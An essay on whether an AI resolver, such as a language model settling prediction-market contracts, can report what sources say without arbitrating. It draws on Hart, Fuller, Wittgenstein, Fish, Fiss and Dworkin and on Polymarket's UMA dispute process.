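# Whether an AI can read the truth without arbitrating it

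## The claim that an AI can stick to what the sources say

Automated interpretation is the use of an AI system to work out what a set of sources means for a question, such as whether an insurance policy covers an accident, whether an event happened before a deadline, or whether an online comment counts as abuse. People have traditionally done this work, but they disagree, make mistakes, and sometimes stand to gain from one of the answers. Some software designers and legal writers therefore hope to give the job to a machine that would report only what the sources say. Critics reply that interpretation often, or always, requires a judgment that the sources don't contain.

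The AIs discussed here are mostly large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text which words tend to appear near which others and use those patterns to write answers. A prompt is the text a user or developer gives the model, consisting of the question and any instructions for answering it.

In retrieval, a program searches the web or a collection of documents before the model answers. It picks out passages that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt, so that the model can use material outside its training.

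On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts whose value depends on a future event. A contract on rain might pay a dollar if it rains on Tuesday and nothing if it doesn't. The market publishes written rules, called resolution criteria, for what counts as Yes or No. A resolver (a person, committee, vote or model) declares the outcome.

Annotation means attaching labels to data. An annotator might read a comment, consult written guidelines and mark the comment "abusive" or "not abusive". Developers use such labels to train and score models.

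### The claim and its appeal

In its strongest form, the claim is that if the sources and instructions are fixed beforehand, and a model only interprets the sources as instructed, nobody's judgment enters. The answer would then follow from materials that everyone could inspect. Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, trace this hope back at least to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century. The boldest legal formalists who followed him imagined laws that a machine could apply with perfect reliability.

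Versions of this claim vary in ambition. In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposes that each contract specify its model, prompt and sources before trading opens, and that the model's output decide who gets paid. In 2024, Judge Kevin Newsom of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit suggested only that asking models what words ordinarily mean might involve less discretion than choosing among dictionaries, and he rejected "robo judges". Kieffaber (2025) goes furthest in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, defending an imaginary state-run model that would replace every judge and apply statutes with perfect neutrality.

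Part of the appeal is consistency. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant looked and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, whereas professional judges in the same experiment showed the opposite pattern. Prompting the model to behave more like the judges failed. So a model can disregard a consideration that formal rules exclude, and do so more consistently than trained people. The experiment does not show whether precedent always points to a single answer.

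Literal consistency, meaning the same output every time, takes some engineering. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* points out that the same model, prompt and settings can give different outputs, because graphics chips finish their parallel calculations in a slightly different order on each run and the tiny differences compound. A trader who lost could rerun the prompt and get the opposite result. The problem looks solvable, since the developer EigenAI obtained identical outputs in all of 10,000 test runs by standardizing the hardware and the mathematical software. But repeatability guarantees little, because a program that answers Yes to every doubtful question is also repeatable.

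A model also has no money on the outcome. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, a blog post from a company that runs AI-settled markets, puts this idea in exact terms. Let Y be the true answer, W the state of the world, θ the record of who has bet how much on which side, and Ŷ the reported answer. The report is "credibly neutral" if the bets make no difference to it once Y and W are fixed:

P(Ŷ | Y, W, θ) = P(Ŷ | Y, W) for every θ.

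A person who proposes an outcome after looking at the bets fails this test. A model whose weights and prompt stay fixed from before the market opens comes close to passing it. Gensyn observes that a potato does too, since no bet can change what it does. The test excludes only bribery and self-interest. A model that always counted drizzle as rain would pass it perfectly, even though it would be settling a question that the word "rain" leaves open.

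Another attraction of AI settlement is that everyone knows the rules in advance. Hall accepts that models will make mistakes, and thinks traders can allow for a known model's tendencies before they bet. When Gensyn (2026) launched its market, Delphi, the company advertised AI settlement as removing the risk of human manipulation or bias. Gensyn's *Building Delphi*, a more technical account of the product, is more careful. It concedes that the AI judge is fallible and promises that people can trace a bad settlement to a specific prompt, model and run. That is a real improvement on an unexplained ruling, but tracing helps a losing trader only because there are points where the system could have decided differently.

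### Choosing an answer and having the final say

"Arbitrate" can mean choosing between answers that the materials leave open, or having the final say. People arguing about AI judges tend to confuse the two. In Scrabble, a referee who looks up a challenged word in the agreed dictionary can have the final say without choosing between open answers.

Suppose the players in a word game agree that Ana will look up any challenged word in one dictionary, and that her answer will stand. Somebody plays "quoin", Ana finds it, and the points count. She had the final say but made no choice, because anyone who could read would have reported the same thing. Later somebody plays "pierogi", and the house rules forbid foreign words. A guest who isn't playing says the word is English by now. The dictionary lists the word and also gives its Polish origin, so the guest has picked one of two defensible answers,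 but he has no say in the game and the players ignore him.

Ana was *reading* when she answered the question about "quoin", which means she reported an answer that other competent readers with the same sources and instructions would also give. The guest was *arbitrating*, which means choosing among answers that the sources and instructions leave open. Ana's answer had *binding effect* because it settled the matter for others, and an arbitration can have binding effect too. *Interpretive discretion* is the room a reader has to choose between defensible readings. Ana had none over "quoin" and would have had some over "pierogi". Disagreement between readers is a sign of discretion but doesn't prove it, since readers also disagree when one of them has made a mistake.

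The same separation appears in practice. In Newsom's case, two chatbots answered the question of whether installing a trampoline counts as "landscaping", but their answers bound nobody because the court decided the case on another ground. Gensyn proposes a system with the separation built in. Its model would report an outcome, and holders of a digital token could then overturn the report with at least a share α of the vote, where α is greater than one half.

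Suppose the model is wrong with probability ε, and overturning its report takes a share α of the votes. Somebody who wants a false outcome then needs α of the votes to overturn a correct report, but only about 1 − α to block the correction of a wrong one. Gensyn measures the system's vulnerability as the larger of (1 − ε)(1 − α) and εα. Raising α shrinks the first quantity and enlarges the second, so the best threshold is where the two are equal, at α = 1 − ε. With an error rate of 5%, overturning the model should take 95% of the vote, and the vulnerability is 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%.

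At that threshold, voters would seldom reverse the model's answer, so the model would effectively make most of the binding decisions even though the vote formally comes last. The calculation also assumes that there is a true answer for the model to get wrong, so the proof covers only questions that have one. Gensyn concedes that many real markets depend on a judgment call rather than a discoverable fact. For those markets, it is hard to say what ε would measure.

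### Three rival claims

The most sweeping objection is that every reading involves a choice. Coan and Surden describe its background in the work of the American legal realists, who stressed how often the law leaves the answer open and derided the formalists' hope as "mechanical jurisprudence". Ana and "quoin" look like a counterexample, but a defender can answer that competent readers share habits and so make the same choice without noticing it. Showing that all readers agree would not refute this answer, because shared habits would also produce agreement. The dispute is about what following a rule involves. But if every competent reader would make the same choice, it makes little practical difference to the result which of them, or which machine, does the reading.

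A more moderate view is that only some readings involve a choice. Coan and Surden cite Surden's earlier argument that many legal contexts are indeterminate but others are determinate enough to suit computation. Prediction markets seem to show the same mixture. According to Oxford Law Blogs, most contracts on Polymarket, one of the largest platforms, resolve automatically, and problems arise when traders disagree about whether an event met the contract's condition. *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, a study of contract wording on Polymarket and its competitor Kalshi, had to give disputed contracts extra weight in its sample because disputes are rare. I would not treat the rate of disputes as the rate of open questions, though.

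 A challenger on Polymarket has to post a deposit, and a trader with ten dollars at stake may well let a doubtful outcome pass.

Coan and Surden defend a "law of conservation of judgment," which holds that people can shift value judgments from one decision-maker or stage to another, but that a judgment removed from one part of the process reappears elsewhere. They call the analogy with physics rough. Hall partly agrees, since he wants people to set rules for all cases instead of ruling on single ones, and he considers that shift progress. An instruction would be evidence against the law if it settled one question without raising another and if writing it required no contestable choice.

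### One question from sources to answer

Gensyn's example of a bet on whether it rained on Tuesday is simple enough to follow from beginning to end. Suppose that the contract is about London and that the prompt tells the model to check three named weather services. A choice could enter at any of these steps:

1. Training. Long before anyone bets, the model picks up its patterns for "rain" from text that people wrote and, in many systems, from labels that annotators attached. Where the annotators disagreed, a developer had to do something about it.
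2. Writing the question. The contract's creator settles, or forgets to settle, where London ends and which hours count as Tuesday.
3. Choosing the sources. Somebody picked these three services and left out the others.
4. Retrieval. A program turns the question into searches and selects passages. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* describes a resolver that first rewrites each market question to make its dates precise and its wording easier to search. A rewrite that turned "rain" into "precipitation" would let in snow.
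5. Choosing a method of interpretation. "Rain" could take its everyday sense, a meteorologist's definition, or the sense that best fits the contract's purpose. A farmer insuring a crop and a couple planning a picnic might want different ones.
6. Applying the words to the facts. One service records a drizzle that barely wet the pavement.
7. Deciding when the evidence is enough. Two services report rain and the third reports none. If the model puts the probability of rain at 70%, a rule of "more likely than not" gives Yes, and a rule that requires 90% does not. If all three websites are down, the contract still needs an outcome.
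8. Issuing the answer. The output may differ from one run to the next, and the market then pays out on whichever answer it receives.

On a day of steady downpour, almost none of this matters, because any of the three services, any sensible meaning of "rain" and any reasonable standard of proof will give Yes. On the day of the drizzle, the method, the application of the word and the standard of proof could each reverse the result, even with the same model and prompt. The amount of discretion therefore depends on the facts as well as the instructions, and whoever writes the contract on Monday cannot know what Tuesday's weather will be. This favors the moderate view, at least about the reader's own part of the work, which does not include choosing the sources because the contract's writer did that on both days.

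The writer could tighten the rule by defining rain as at least 0.2 millimeters at one named gauge between midnight and midnight. Drizzle then becomes an easy case. But the writer still has to choose the figure and the gauge, and a broken gauge becomes a serious problem because the contract names no other source. Coan and Surden's law would lead one to expect this. Still, the writer chooses only once, before anyone knows the weather, and that choice can settle a year of Tuesdays, while the gauge might fail on two or three of them. Judgment has moved to an earlier step, and the reader seems to have less of it to exercise.

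## Whether a rule can be applied without interpreting it

Even in a steady downpour, the reader of the London contract has to apply the word "rain" to the falling water. Nobody hesitates to do this, but on the most sweeping of the three rival claims, the reader has still made a choice without noticing it. Philosophers argued about this long before language models existed, and one of their favorite examples is a rule about a park.

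### No vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule clearly covers cars. It is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and airplanes, and surveys have since found ordinary speakers divided over such cases. Hart called the clear cases the core of the word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra, after the half-shadow around a full shadow.

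Hart argues that there must be a core because people could not use general words to tell each other what to do unless each word had some standard instance that nobody doubted. There is also a penumbra, because some things share only some features with the standard instance. An electric toy car has wheels, a seat and a motor, but it may be quiet. Neither the toy's features nor logic can settle whether it is a vehicle for the purpose of the rule. A judge can deduce that the rule forbids the toy if it is a vehicle, but the dispute is about whether it is one. Hart concludes that in the penumbra somebody has to choose, and should do so by thinking about social aims. The aims need not be good ones, since a Nazi court that picked the sentence most likely to terrorize the public was also choosing intelligently in the light of an aim.

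A judge can hide the choice, even from himself. Suppose he notices that a car normally runs on land, can carry a person and can propel itself, and decides that anything with those three features is a vehicle. His test bans the electric toy car and lets in bicycles and airplanes. These results follow logically from the test, but the judge chose the features. Hart's essay cites a real case of this kind, *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), about a stolen airplane and a law against taking stolen vehicles across state lines. The Supreme Court gave "vehicle" its everyday sense and overturned the conviction. Hart remarks that reading a criminal law this way may be a deliberate policy of fairness to the accused, so taking the obvious meaning can also be a choice, and perhaps a good one.

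Hart considered whether the city could write a better rule in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He said that general words have an *open texture*, a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, meaning that they settle some cases clearly and leave others open. Instructions for interpretation help only up to a point, because they consist of general words too. For example, lawyers have a rule of thumb that "cars, trucks and other vehicles" covers only vehicles of the same kind as cars and trucks, but someone still has to decide whether a motor scooter is of the same kind.

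Hart's deeper reason is that the city council cannot foresee everything somebody might bring to the park, and it has no settled wishes about things it never imagined. It has decided that peace and quiet matter more than the convenience of driving through, but not whether they matter more than the pleasure children take in electric toy cars, because that question never came up. Neither a perfect dictionary nor a perfect record of what the council members were thinking would answer it.

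The council can still close the gap by banning anything that moves under its own power. Hart accepts that this works, though it means settling future cases "in the dark". His point also challenges Coan and Surden's law of conservation of judgment. Once the council adopts the definition, the guard at the gate no longer has to decide about toy cars, but the council never weighed toy cars against quiet either. A judgment on that question seems to have disappeared, although under the law it should only have moved. The council did make a broader judgment that a rigid rule is worth a few silly results, and Coan and Surden could fairly say that this is where the judgment went. Their law then holds only if one broad judgment can stand in for many narrow ones that nobody made.

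Hart is just as firm about the core. Some sceptics deny that rules ever bind a judge. Hart thought they were sometimes disappointed absolutists, who expected a rule to cover every case and, when it didn't, concluded that there was no rule. One of their arguments is that whoever has the last word on what a rule means really makes the rule. Hart answers with a game that has an official scorer. The scorer's ruling stands even if he is drunk and records a run when the batsman never moved, but the players can see that he got it wrong because the game has a scoring rule apart from him. If the only rule were that the score is whatever the scorer likes, he could not get it wrong. So a reading does not become an arbitration just because it is binding. On Hart's account, applying "vehicle" to a car is reading and applying it to a toy car is arbitrating, which is almost exactly the moderate claim.

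### The truck on a pedestal

Lon Fuller, a law professor at Harvard, thought the core was much less solid than this. His reply to Hart, *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958), was printed in the *Harvard Law Review* together with Hart's essay. Fuller supposes that some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park. Other residents consider it an eyesore and invoke the rule against vehicles. The truck is about as standard a vehicle as there is, yet it would be odd to think the council made the rule to keep out memorials.

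Fuller explains the easy cases by saying that the reader has taken the rule's purpose into account without having to think about it. A noisy car has to stay out whether the council wanted quiet or wanted to protect people out for a stroll. For the same reason, nobody worries about the difference between a Ford and a Cadillac. Fuller also objects that judges seldom interpret single words. He imagines a law that fines anyone five dollars for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who was asleep sitting upright at three in the morning, waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but was still awake. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined the second man and let the passenger go would be unfaithful to the law, and he plainly expects the answer to be no.

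In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) takes Fuller to be insisting that the language of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself. This is narrower than the claim that applying a rule always involves a choice, because a reader might always need to consult the rule's purpose without always having to choose. When a car drives up, quiet and safety are both reasons to keep it out, so a reader who consults both has nothing to choose between. The reader does have a choice with a bicycle, which is quiet but can knock people down. Purposes therefore have clear and unsettled cases too, and Fuller's argument changes which cases are easy without showing that none are. It may even leave the judge with less freedom than Hart does, since Schauer observes that purpose still constrains Fuller's judge in the doubtful cases where Hart allows discretion.

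Hart had already considered treating the aims behind a rule as part of the rule, so that a judge deciding a doubtful case would be drawing out something implicit in it. He rejected this for two reasons. First, he thought it plainer to say that the law is incomplete and that judges fill the gaps by thinking about social aims. Second, if every application depended on aims, every question would look like one from the penumbra of doubtful cases, and nothing would be left of the idea that rules control what courts decide. The second reason seems too strong, since the noisy car remains a perfectly clear case on Fuller's own account, which relies on the rule's aim.

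A later distinction makes the truck example somewhat less contentious. In *The Interpretation-Construction Distinction* (2010), the American legal theorist Lawrence Solum reserves "interpretation" for finding out what a text means and "construction" for giving the text legal effect. Interpretation can usually clear up ambiguity, since context tends to show whether "bank" means a financial institution or the side of a river. Vagueness is harder to resolve, because a person can know what "suit" means and still be unsure whether a particular jacket counts as part of one. Traders had this problem when they bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. In such cases somebody has to decide where to draw the line, which is construction in Solum's sense.

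In Solum's terms, we learn by interpretation that a working truck is a vehicle, and decide by construction whether the city must refuse the memorial. Hart could therefore be right about the word while Fuller is right about the memorial. A lexicographer could testify that the truck is a vehicle, but the court would still have to decide whether the city must refuse it.

Solum also holds that construction takes place in every case, because somebody has to give effect to even the clearest text. It doesn't always involve a choice. With an ordinary car, the effect follows from the meaning, and any lawyer would apply the rule the same way. But the truck shows that giving effect to the text is a separate step. Anyone who promises only to report what a text means has promised less than it may seem, because the report does not settle whether the truck can stay. Fuller might add that the two stages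 are harder to separate than this suggests, since he worked out what "sleep" meant in the station by asking what the law was for.

### Wittgenstein's regress

Hart remarked that rules of interpretation need interpreting themselves. If every rule needs another rule to explain it, the explanations never end. The classic treatment of this problem is in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953.

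Wittgenstein imagines teaching a pupil to write number series. The pupil learns to follow the order "+2" and passes every test up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012, and believes he is going on in the same way. The teacher can't correct him by repeating the old examples, because the pupil has understood the order as "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000", and the examples all fit that rule, as well as countless others. The teacher, too, then seems to be picking one interpretation out of many when he writes 1002.

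The argument against this conclusion, which Wittgenstein gives in sections 198 to 201, can be set out in steps:

1. Suppose that nobody can follow a rule without first interpreting it.
2. An interpretation is another way of putting the rule, such as "write the next number but one".
3. A person can misunderstand this new wording as easily as the old one. The pupil could take "next but one" in his own peculiar way.
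4. By the supposition, then, the interpretation needs an interpretation, and so does that one, without end.
5. So nobody ever follows a rule. Nobody ever breaks one either, because any action at all would fit the rule on some interpretation.
6. But people follow and break rules every day. The supposition is false.

Wittgenstein concludes that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". His example is a signpost. A walker turns in the direction of the arrow because she has learned to react to signposts that way, in a society where people regularly use them. She doesn't consider whether the arrow might point from its tip to its tail. If someone asks her to justify the turn, she can give a reason or two, but then she has no more to give.

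Wittgenstein also considers the comparison with machines, which still appeals to people who hope law can be applied mechanically. A drawing of a machine seems to contain all its future movements already, although a real machine can bend, break or melt. The drawing seems to fix the movements so completely only because the people looking at it have learned to derive them from it, and the comparison was supposed to explain that skill.

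How much this weakens the claim that every reading involves a choice depends largely on what "interpretation" means. Wittgenstein restricts the word to substituting one expression of a rule for another. If someone uses it for any understanding at all, then all reading is interpretation by definition, but it doesn't follow that the reader chose anything.

Section 186 is more promising for the defender. Wittgenstein says there that it would almost be more correct to speak of "a new decision" at every step of the series. But he says only "almost", and he is arguing against the idea that the pupil needs a fresh intuition for each number. By section 219 he writes, "When I obey a rule, I do not choose." He also distinguishes a doubt that somebody could have in certain circumstances from a doubt that anyone actually has. The odd pupil shows that the first kind is possible, but not that the teacher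 had alternatives in mind.

The reply about shared habits still needs an answer. Competent readers may all make the same choice without noticing. If another rule guides that choice, the regress starts again. If nothing guides it, it is hard to distinguish from what Wittgenstein calls obeying a rule blindly, and the word "choice" adds only that people with different training would have acted differently. That is true, so the trainers have a lot of influence over the answer, but it does not mean the reader has any discretion.

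Scholars disagree about Wittgenstein's aim in §201. *The Paradox in PU § 201* says he is attacking the idea that understanding always requires an act of interpretation between the words and their use. Lane, in *Resolution in §201 of the Philosophical Investigations*, argues that the section undermines itself and that nobody should extract a definite theory of rule-following from it. The six steps don't depend on Wittgenstein having had a theory, so they hold on either reading.

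Their regress argument shows that some rule-following happens without interpretation, but it doesn't show which. No step mentions vehicles or cars. To count the car in the park as such a case, one has to observe that competent speakers call it a vehicle without hesitating and agree with one another when they do. Wittgenstein thinks that language depends on agreement of this kind, and he notes that mathematicians don't come to blows over whether somebody has followed a rule. Litigants sometimes disagree fiercely about that, so how often rules can be applied without interpretation has to be found out case by case.

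### Rules that professionals share

If training makes the signpost clear, professional training might also make clear some of the cases that puzzle everyone else. Owen Fiss, a law professor at Yale, argued along these lines in the early 1980s, as Mautner (2007) explains in *Colloquium on Owen Fiss' "Objectivity and Interpretation" and "Judging as a Practice"*. Fiss grants that judging has a personal element, but he says that "disciplining rules", the norms of the legal profession, constrain it. They specify what is relevant and how much weight the judge should give it. The people who accept these rules form an "interpretive community", and a judge who follows the rules decides objectively, in the sense that the decision is not merely personal.

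Stanley Fish, a literary theorist who also wrote on law, replied in *Fish v. Fiss* (1984) with a version of the regress. The disciplining rules are also texts, so a judge who needs rules to read will need more rules to read those. In Fish's example, a basketball coach tells a beginner to take only good shots. When the beginner asks what a good shot is, the coach says it is one taken close to the basket with no defender in the way. In the last seconds of a game, with his team a point behind, the beginner gets the ball in a crowd of defenders and follows the rule by holding on to it until the buzzer. The coach could keep adding exceptions, starting with one for the last seconds, but a player who has really learned the game doesn't need the list.

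Fish thinks readers are not free to interpret as they like, because they always read from within a practice. Looking back on the exchange in *The theory debates of 1980s* (2022), he says that Fiss and the philosopher Ronald Dworkin both assumed that a multitude of interpretations calls for a constraint. Fiss feared a slide into nihilism without one. The constraints he offered included requiring a judge to be independent of the parties' interests and to listen to grievances he would prefer not to hear. Fish thinks this danger does not exist, and Cornell (1993) describes his position as a recasting of the later Wittgenstein, on which the subjectivism that worried Fiss is an illusion.

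Fish therefore gives the sweeping claim little support, even though he thinks all reading involves interpretation. An experienced player who sees a good shot isn't choosing among possible ways to see it, and neither is a lawyer who sees what a clause means. On this view, readers almost never choose their interpretations freely. Fish gives even less support to the hope for neutrality. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Snapshot Stanley Fish*, he holds that local and partisan commitments always shape the principles people call neutral. Two readers from different schools might report opposite plain meanings for the same text, without hesitating or feeling that they had any discretion. Whoever decided which reader to appoint would have made the choice between those meanings.

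Mautner agrees with Fish that lawyers work largely by instinct, but faults him for leaving out the moments when a judge stops to weigh the alternatives. Fiss's account can accommodate those moments, but Mautner objects that a constraint may allow more than one answer. He describes a group of Orthodox Jews who had given a television interview and then learned that the channel would broadcast it on the Sabbath. Their rabbi told them that this would make them violate the Sabbath, so they asked a court to stop it. One Israeli judge could put freedom of speech first and another freedom of religion, with both following the profession's norms in good faith.

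Fiss concedes part of this. He thought that *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that allowed racial segregation, and *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision that ended it in public schools, may both have been objective, though only *Brown* was correct. His idea of objectivity is therefore a bit like Gensyn's test of neutrality. It excludes bribery and whim but may still leave the answer open.

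Mautner thinks all the interesting cases are like the Sabbath broadcast. If he is right, it is partly because people rarely hire lawyers to dispute the others. His examples are good evidence that shared training leaves some questions open, but weak evidence of how many.

### Judgment without free choice

Hart and Mautner both think that when well-trained judges disagree in good faith, the law may not contain an answer. Dworkin rejected this. In *The Model of Rules* (1967), he complained that people use "discretion" to mean several different things, and he used the example of a sergeant to distinguish them.

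Suppose a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol. It may be hard to tell which five he should take. The sergeant has discretion in a weak sense because he must use judgment, but the order still governs him and he can get it wrong. An official has discretion in a second weak sense when nobody can overrule him, as when an umpire decides whether the runner or the ball reached the base first. If the lieutenant instead tells the sergeant to take any five men he likes, the sergeant has discretion in the strong sense. He might still choose stupidly, but no choice of five would disobey the order.

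Dworkin accused Hart and other positivists of giving judges strong discretion whenever no rule settles a case. His main counterexample is *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case of 1889. Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather to secure an inheritance, and the statute on wills, read literally, gave him the property. The court refused to let him have it, on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin argued that this principle was already part of the law and that the judges had a duty to weigh it, so they were not filling a gap with a policy they happened to like.

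He later argued, in *Hard Cases* (1975), that a hard case normally has a right answer, which is the one that follows from the principles that best fit and justify the settled law. An imaginary judge named Hercules, who has superhuman skill and patience, could work it out. Human judges will often miss it. Their disagreement shows that the question is difficult, but a difficult question can still have a right answer.

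Ana's power to settle challenges in the word game was discretion in Dworkin's second weak sense, meaning only that her rulings were binding. Discretion in his strong sense corresponds to arbitrating. The sergeant ordered to pick his five most experienced men falls in between. He does more than read, since other competent sergeants might pick somebody else, but he does not arbitrate, since the order does not leave the answer open. If hard cases are like that, the moderate claim needs rewording, because some readings would then call for contestable judgment but few or none would call for a free choice.

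Hart probably never gave judges as much freedom as Dworkin suggested. The legal philosopher Roger Shiner argues that Hart's chapter cannot be shown to contain the central element of strong discretion, the absence of any binding standards, though he thinks Hart's own imagery invited the charge. In the chapter, a judge who adds a new case has to defend its resemblance to the old ones as relevant and close enough, and what is relevant depends on the rest of the legal system. Hart calls the result "in effect a choice", but the judge is not as free as someone told to pick any five men. In a postscript published in 1994, after his death, Hart gave principles more room but still held that they sometimes leave the law incomplete. In *Eliminability of "Open Texture" of Law* (2019), Kasatkin also finds that canons of interpretation can reduce open texture but not eliminate it. Kasatkin thinks Dworkin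 would do better to rest the right-answer thesis on the conventions of legal practice and to question whether anyone can criticize them from outside.

Even if Dworkin is right, his theory is little help to someone who hopes to avoid judgment by sticking to the sources. To find the right answer in *Riggs*, a reader must decide which principles best justify the law of wills, and that is partly a moral question. Hercules has less discretion than Hart's judge, but he must make far more judgments. The theory also needs a body of law with enough principles to favor one answer. The house rules of a word game probably don't have enough, so there may be no fact about whether "pierogi" counted as foreign that evening.

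The disagreement affects what a judge should do when two readings look equally good. Foy (2010), in *On Judicial Discretion in Statutory Interpretation*, says that if the conventional methods favor neither reading, the judge should be free to declare that the law supports both and then make a prudent choice. Dworkin would suspect that the judge had stopped looking too soon. He might be right in a particular case, but no real judge has the abilities of Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, that would be needed to check. The two judges in Mautner's Sabbath case could both be certain they had found the right answer, and the outcome for the petitioners would still depend on which of them heard the case.

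## Choosing the sources in disputed prediction markets

The two judges in the Sabbath case could disagree about which norm should prevail, but they had the same facts. Traders in a disputed prediction market often cannot agree on where to get the facts. The writer of a contract usually names a source, such as a government website or "a consensus of credible reporting", so someone who merely follows it would seem to have nothing to choose. Polymarket's disputes are a good test of this because a lot of money depends on them and both sides argue in public.

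### How Polymarket settles a question

Polymarket leaves most of its questions to UMA, a blockchain system whose token holders vote on disputed outcomes. Polymarket's *Resolution*, the company's guide for traders, describes these stages:

1. Proposal. Anyone can propose an outcome by depositing a bond, typically $750. A proposer who is wrong, or too early, loses the bond.
2. Challenge period. For two hours, anyone else can dispute the proposal by depositing the same amount. If nobody does, the proposal becomes final. The proposer gets the bond back with a reward, which Polymarket Guide's *How Do Markets Resolve?* puts at about $5, and nobody can challenge the outcome later.
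3. Second proposal. After a first dispute, somebody proposes an outcome again and a new challenge period begins.
4. Debate. If somebody disputes the second proposal as well, both sides have 24 to 48 hours to post evidence in UMA's chat channels.
5. Vote. Token holders vote for about 48 hours, and a holder with more tokens has more votes. Whoever wins the dispute gets the bond back plus half of the loser's. In rare cases the voters find that neither outcome applies, and every contract pays 50 cents.

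The bonds deter some reasonable disputes as well as frivolous ones. A disputer gains $375 by winning and loses $750 by losing, so someone with no bet on the market breaks even when the chance p of winning satisfies 375p = 750(1 − p), which gives p = 2/3. If the question is evenly balanced (p = 1/2), disputing pays only for a trader whose bet would bring in more than $375 extra if the dispute succeeds.

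The dispute rate is a poor measure of how often questions are open. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, found 558 disputed events among the 140,582 on Polymarket in late October 2025, or about 0.4%. Polymarket told the Wall Street Journal that 0.2% of contracts reach a UMA vote, according to an article on Webull. But the 140,582 events include some that were still running and that nobody could have disputed yet. The procedure also relies on somebody being awake and interested enough to object during a two-hour window. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* makes this point in explaining how a baseball market on the Astros and the Dodgers settled wrongly. On the other hand, some disputes are only about whether a proposal came too soon, not about what the contract means.

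Disputes are rare, but the disputed markets in Wen and colleagues' data had a trading volume of about $972 million. Disputes have also become more common. Market Briefs counted 230 contracts that went to a UMA ruling in April 2026, compared with 79 six months earlier.

Voters stake tokens and vote in secret, and those in the minority lose some of their stake. According to *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds*, this penalty pushes voters toward the majority they expect even when they believe something else. Suppose a voter reads a contract as Yes but thinks there is a 70% chance that most of the tokens will go to No. She has a 70% chance of losing part of her stake if she votes Yes and only a 30% chance if she votes No, so she will vote No if she cares only about her stake.

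UMA's voters resemble readers in that each tries to give the answer that the others will give. On an easy question this does no harm, because everyone expects everyone else to see the right answer. When the answer is doubtful, voters need something else to coordinate on, such as an earlier ruling or the known wishes of the largest token holders. They can then agree by guessing about each other, whereas competent readers agree because they have all consulted the sources.

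Hart Lambur, UMA's co-founder, told DL News that token holders want their token to go up in value and that a manipulated system would make it worthless. That gives voters a good reason not to deny a plain fact in public, but a weaker one to be careful with a question where nobody could show that they were wrong.

Many voters have a financial interest beyond the token they vote with. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had bet on the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power. One prominent voter defended letting bettors vote, arguing that people without a bet don't know enough to judge.

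### Markets that name a single source

The simplest way to keep voters from choosing is to name one source and follow it. In November 2025, traders were betting on when a shutdown of the US federal government would end. According to Hall's essay for a16z crypto, the rule was to use the date on the website of the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that manages federal employees. President Trump signed the funding bill on November 12, but the website didn't show the shutdown as over until November 13, and traders who had bet on the 12th lost.

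Applying this rule required no discretion. Anyone who opened the website would have reported the same date, so the resolver only had to read the answer, even though most people would say the shutdown had ended a day earlier. The contract's writer had already made the choice by letting a website stand in for the event. Fuller might have asked what the rule was for, and the traders probably thought they were betting on the government, not on when its staff would update a website. But a resolver who paid out on the 12th for that reason would have departed from the text.

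Without such a rule, the same problem leads to disputes. In June 2026, traders disagreed about whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, had sold any before May 31. One side said the company had made the sale in time but disclosed it in a regulatory filing only after the deadline. UMA's voters had to decide whether the deadline applied to the sale or to the evidence for it. They settled the market as No, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026).

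Someone can also falsify a named source deliberately. Hall describes a contract on territorial control in Ukraine that was to settle by a particular online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the result. A resolver who followed the map would have reported whatever the editor had drawn. Even an honest mapmaker has to decide where the line runs when two armies are contesting a town, so the map already includes some judgment. Measuring instruments are not much safer. In April 2026, a market on the temperature in Paris settled on the reading of one airport sensor, which contradicted every other weather source in the city. Gensyn reports that one trader won more than $21,000 and that the authorities were looking into whether someone had tampered with the sensor, perhaps with a hairdryer.

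If the source has plainly failed, the platform can refuse to follow it. One Polymarket market was about whether DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts before March, according to doge-tracker.com. The site showed more than $3 billion, but Polymarket decided it was unreliable, closed the market and refunded all losses, as Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* recounts. The refund may well have been fair, but it means a named source binds only until someone with authority loses confidence in it. Rejecting a tracker but accepting a day-old government page requires a judgment about how bad a source has to be before the platform stops following it.

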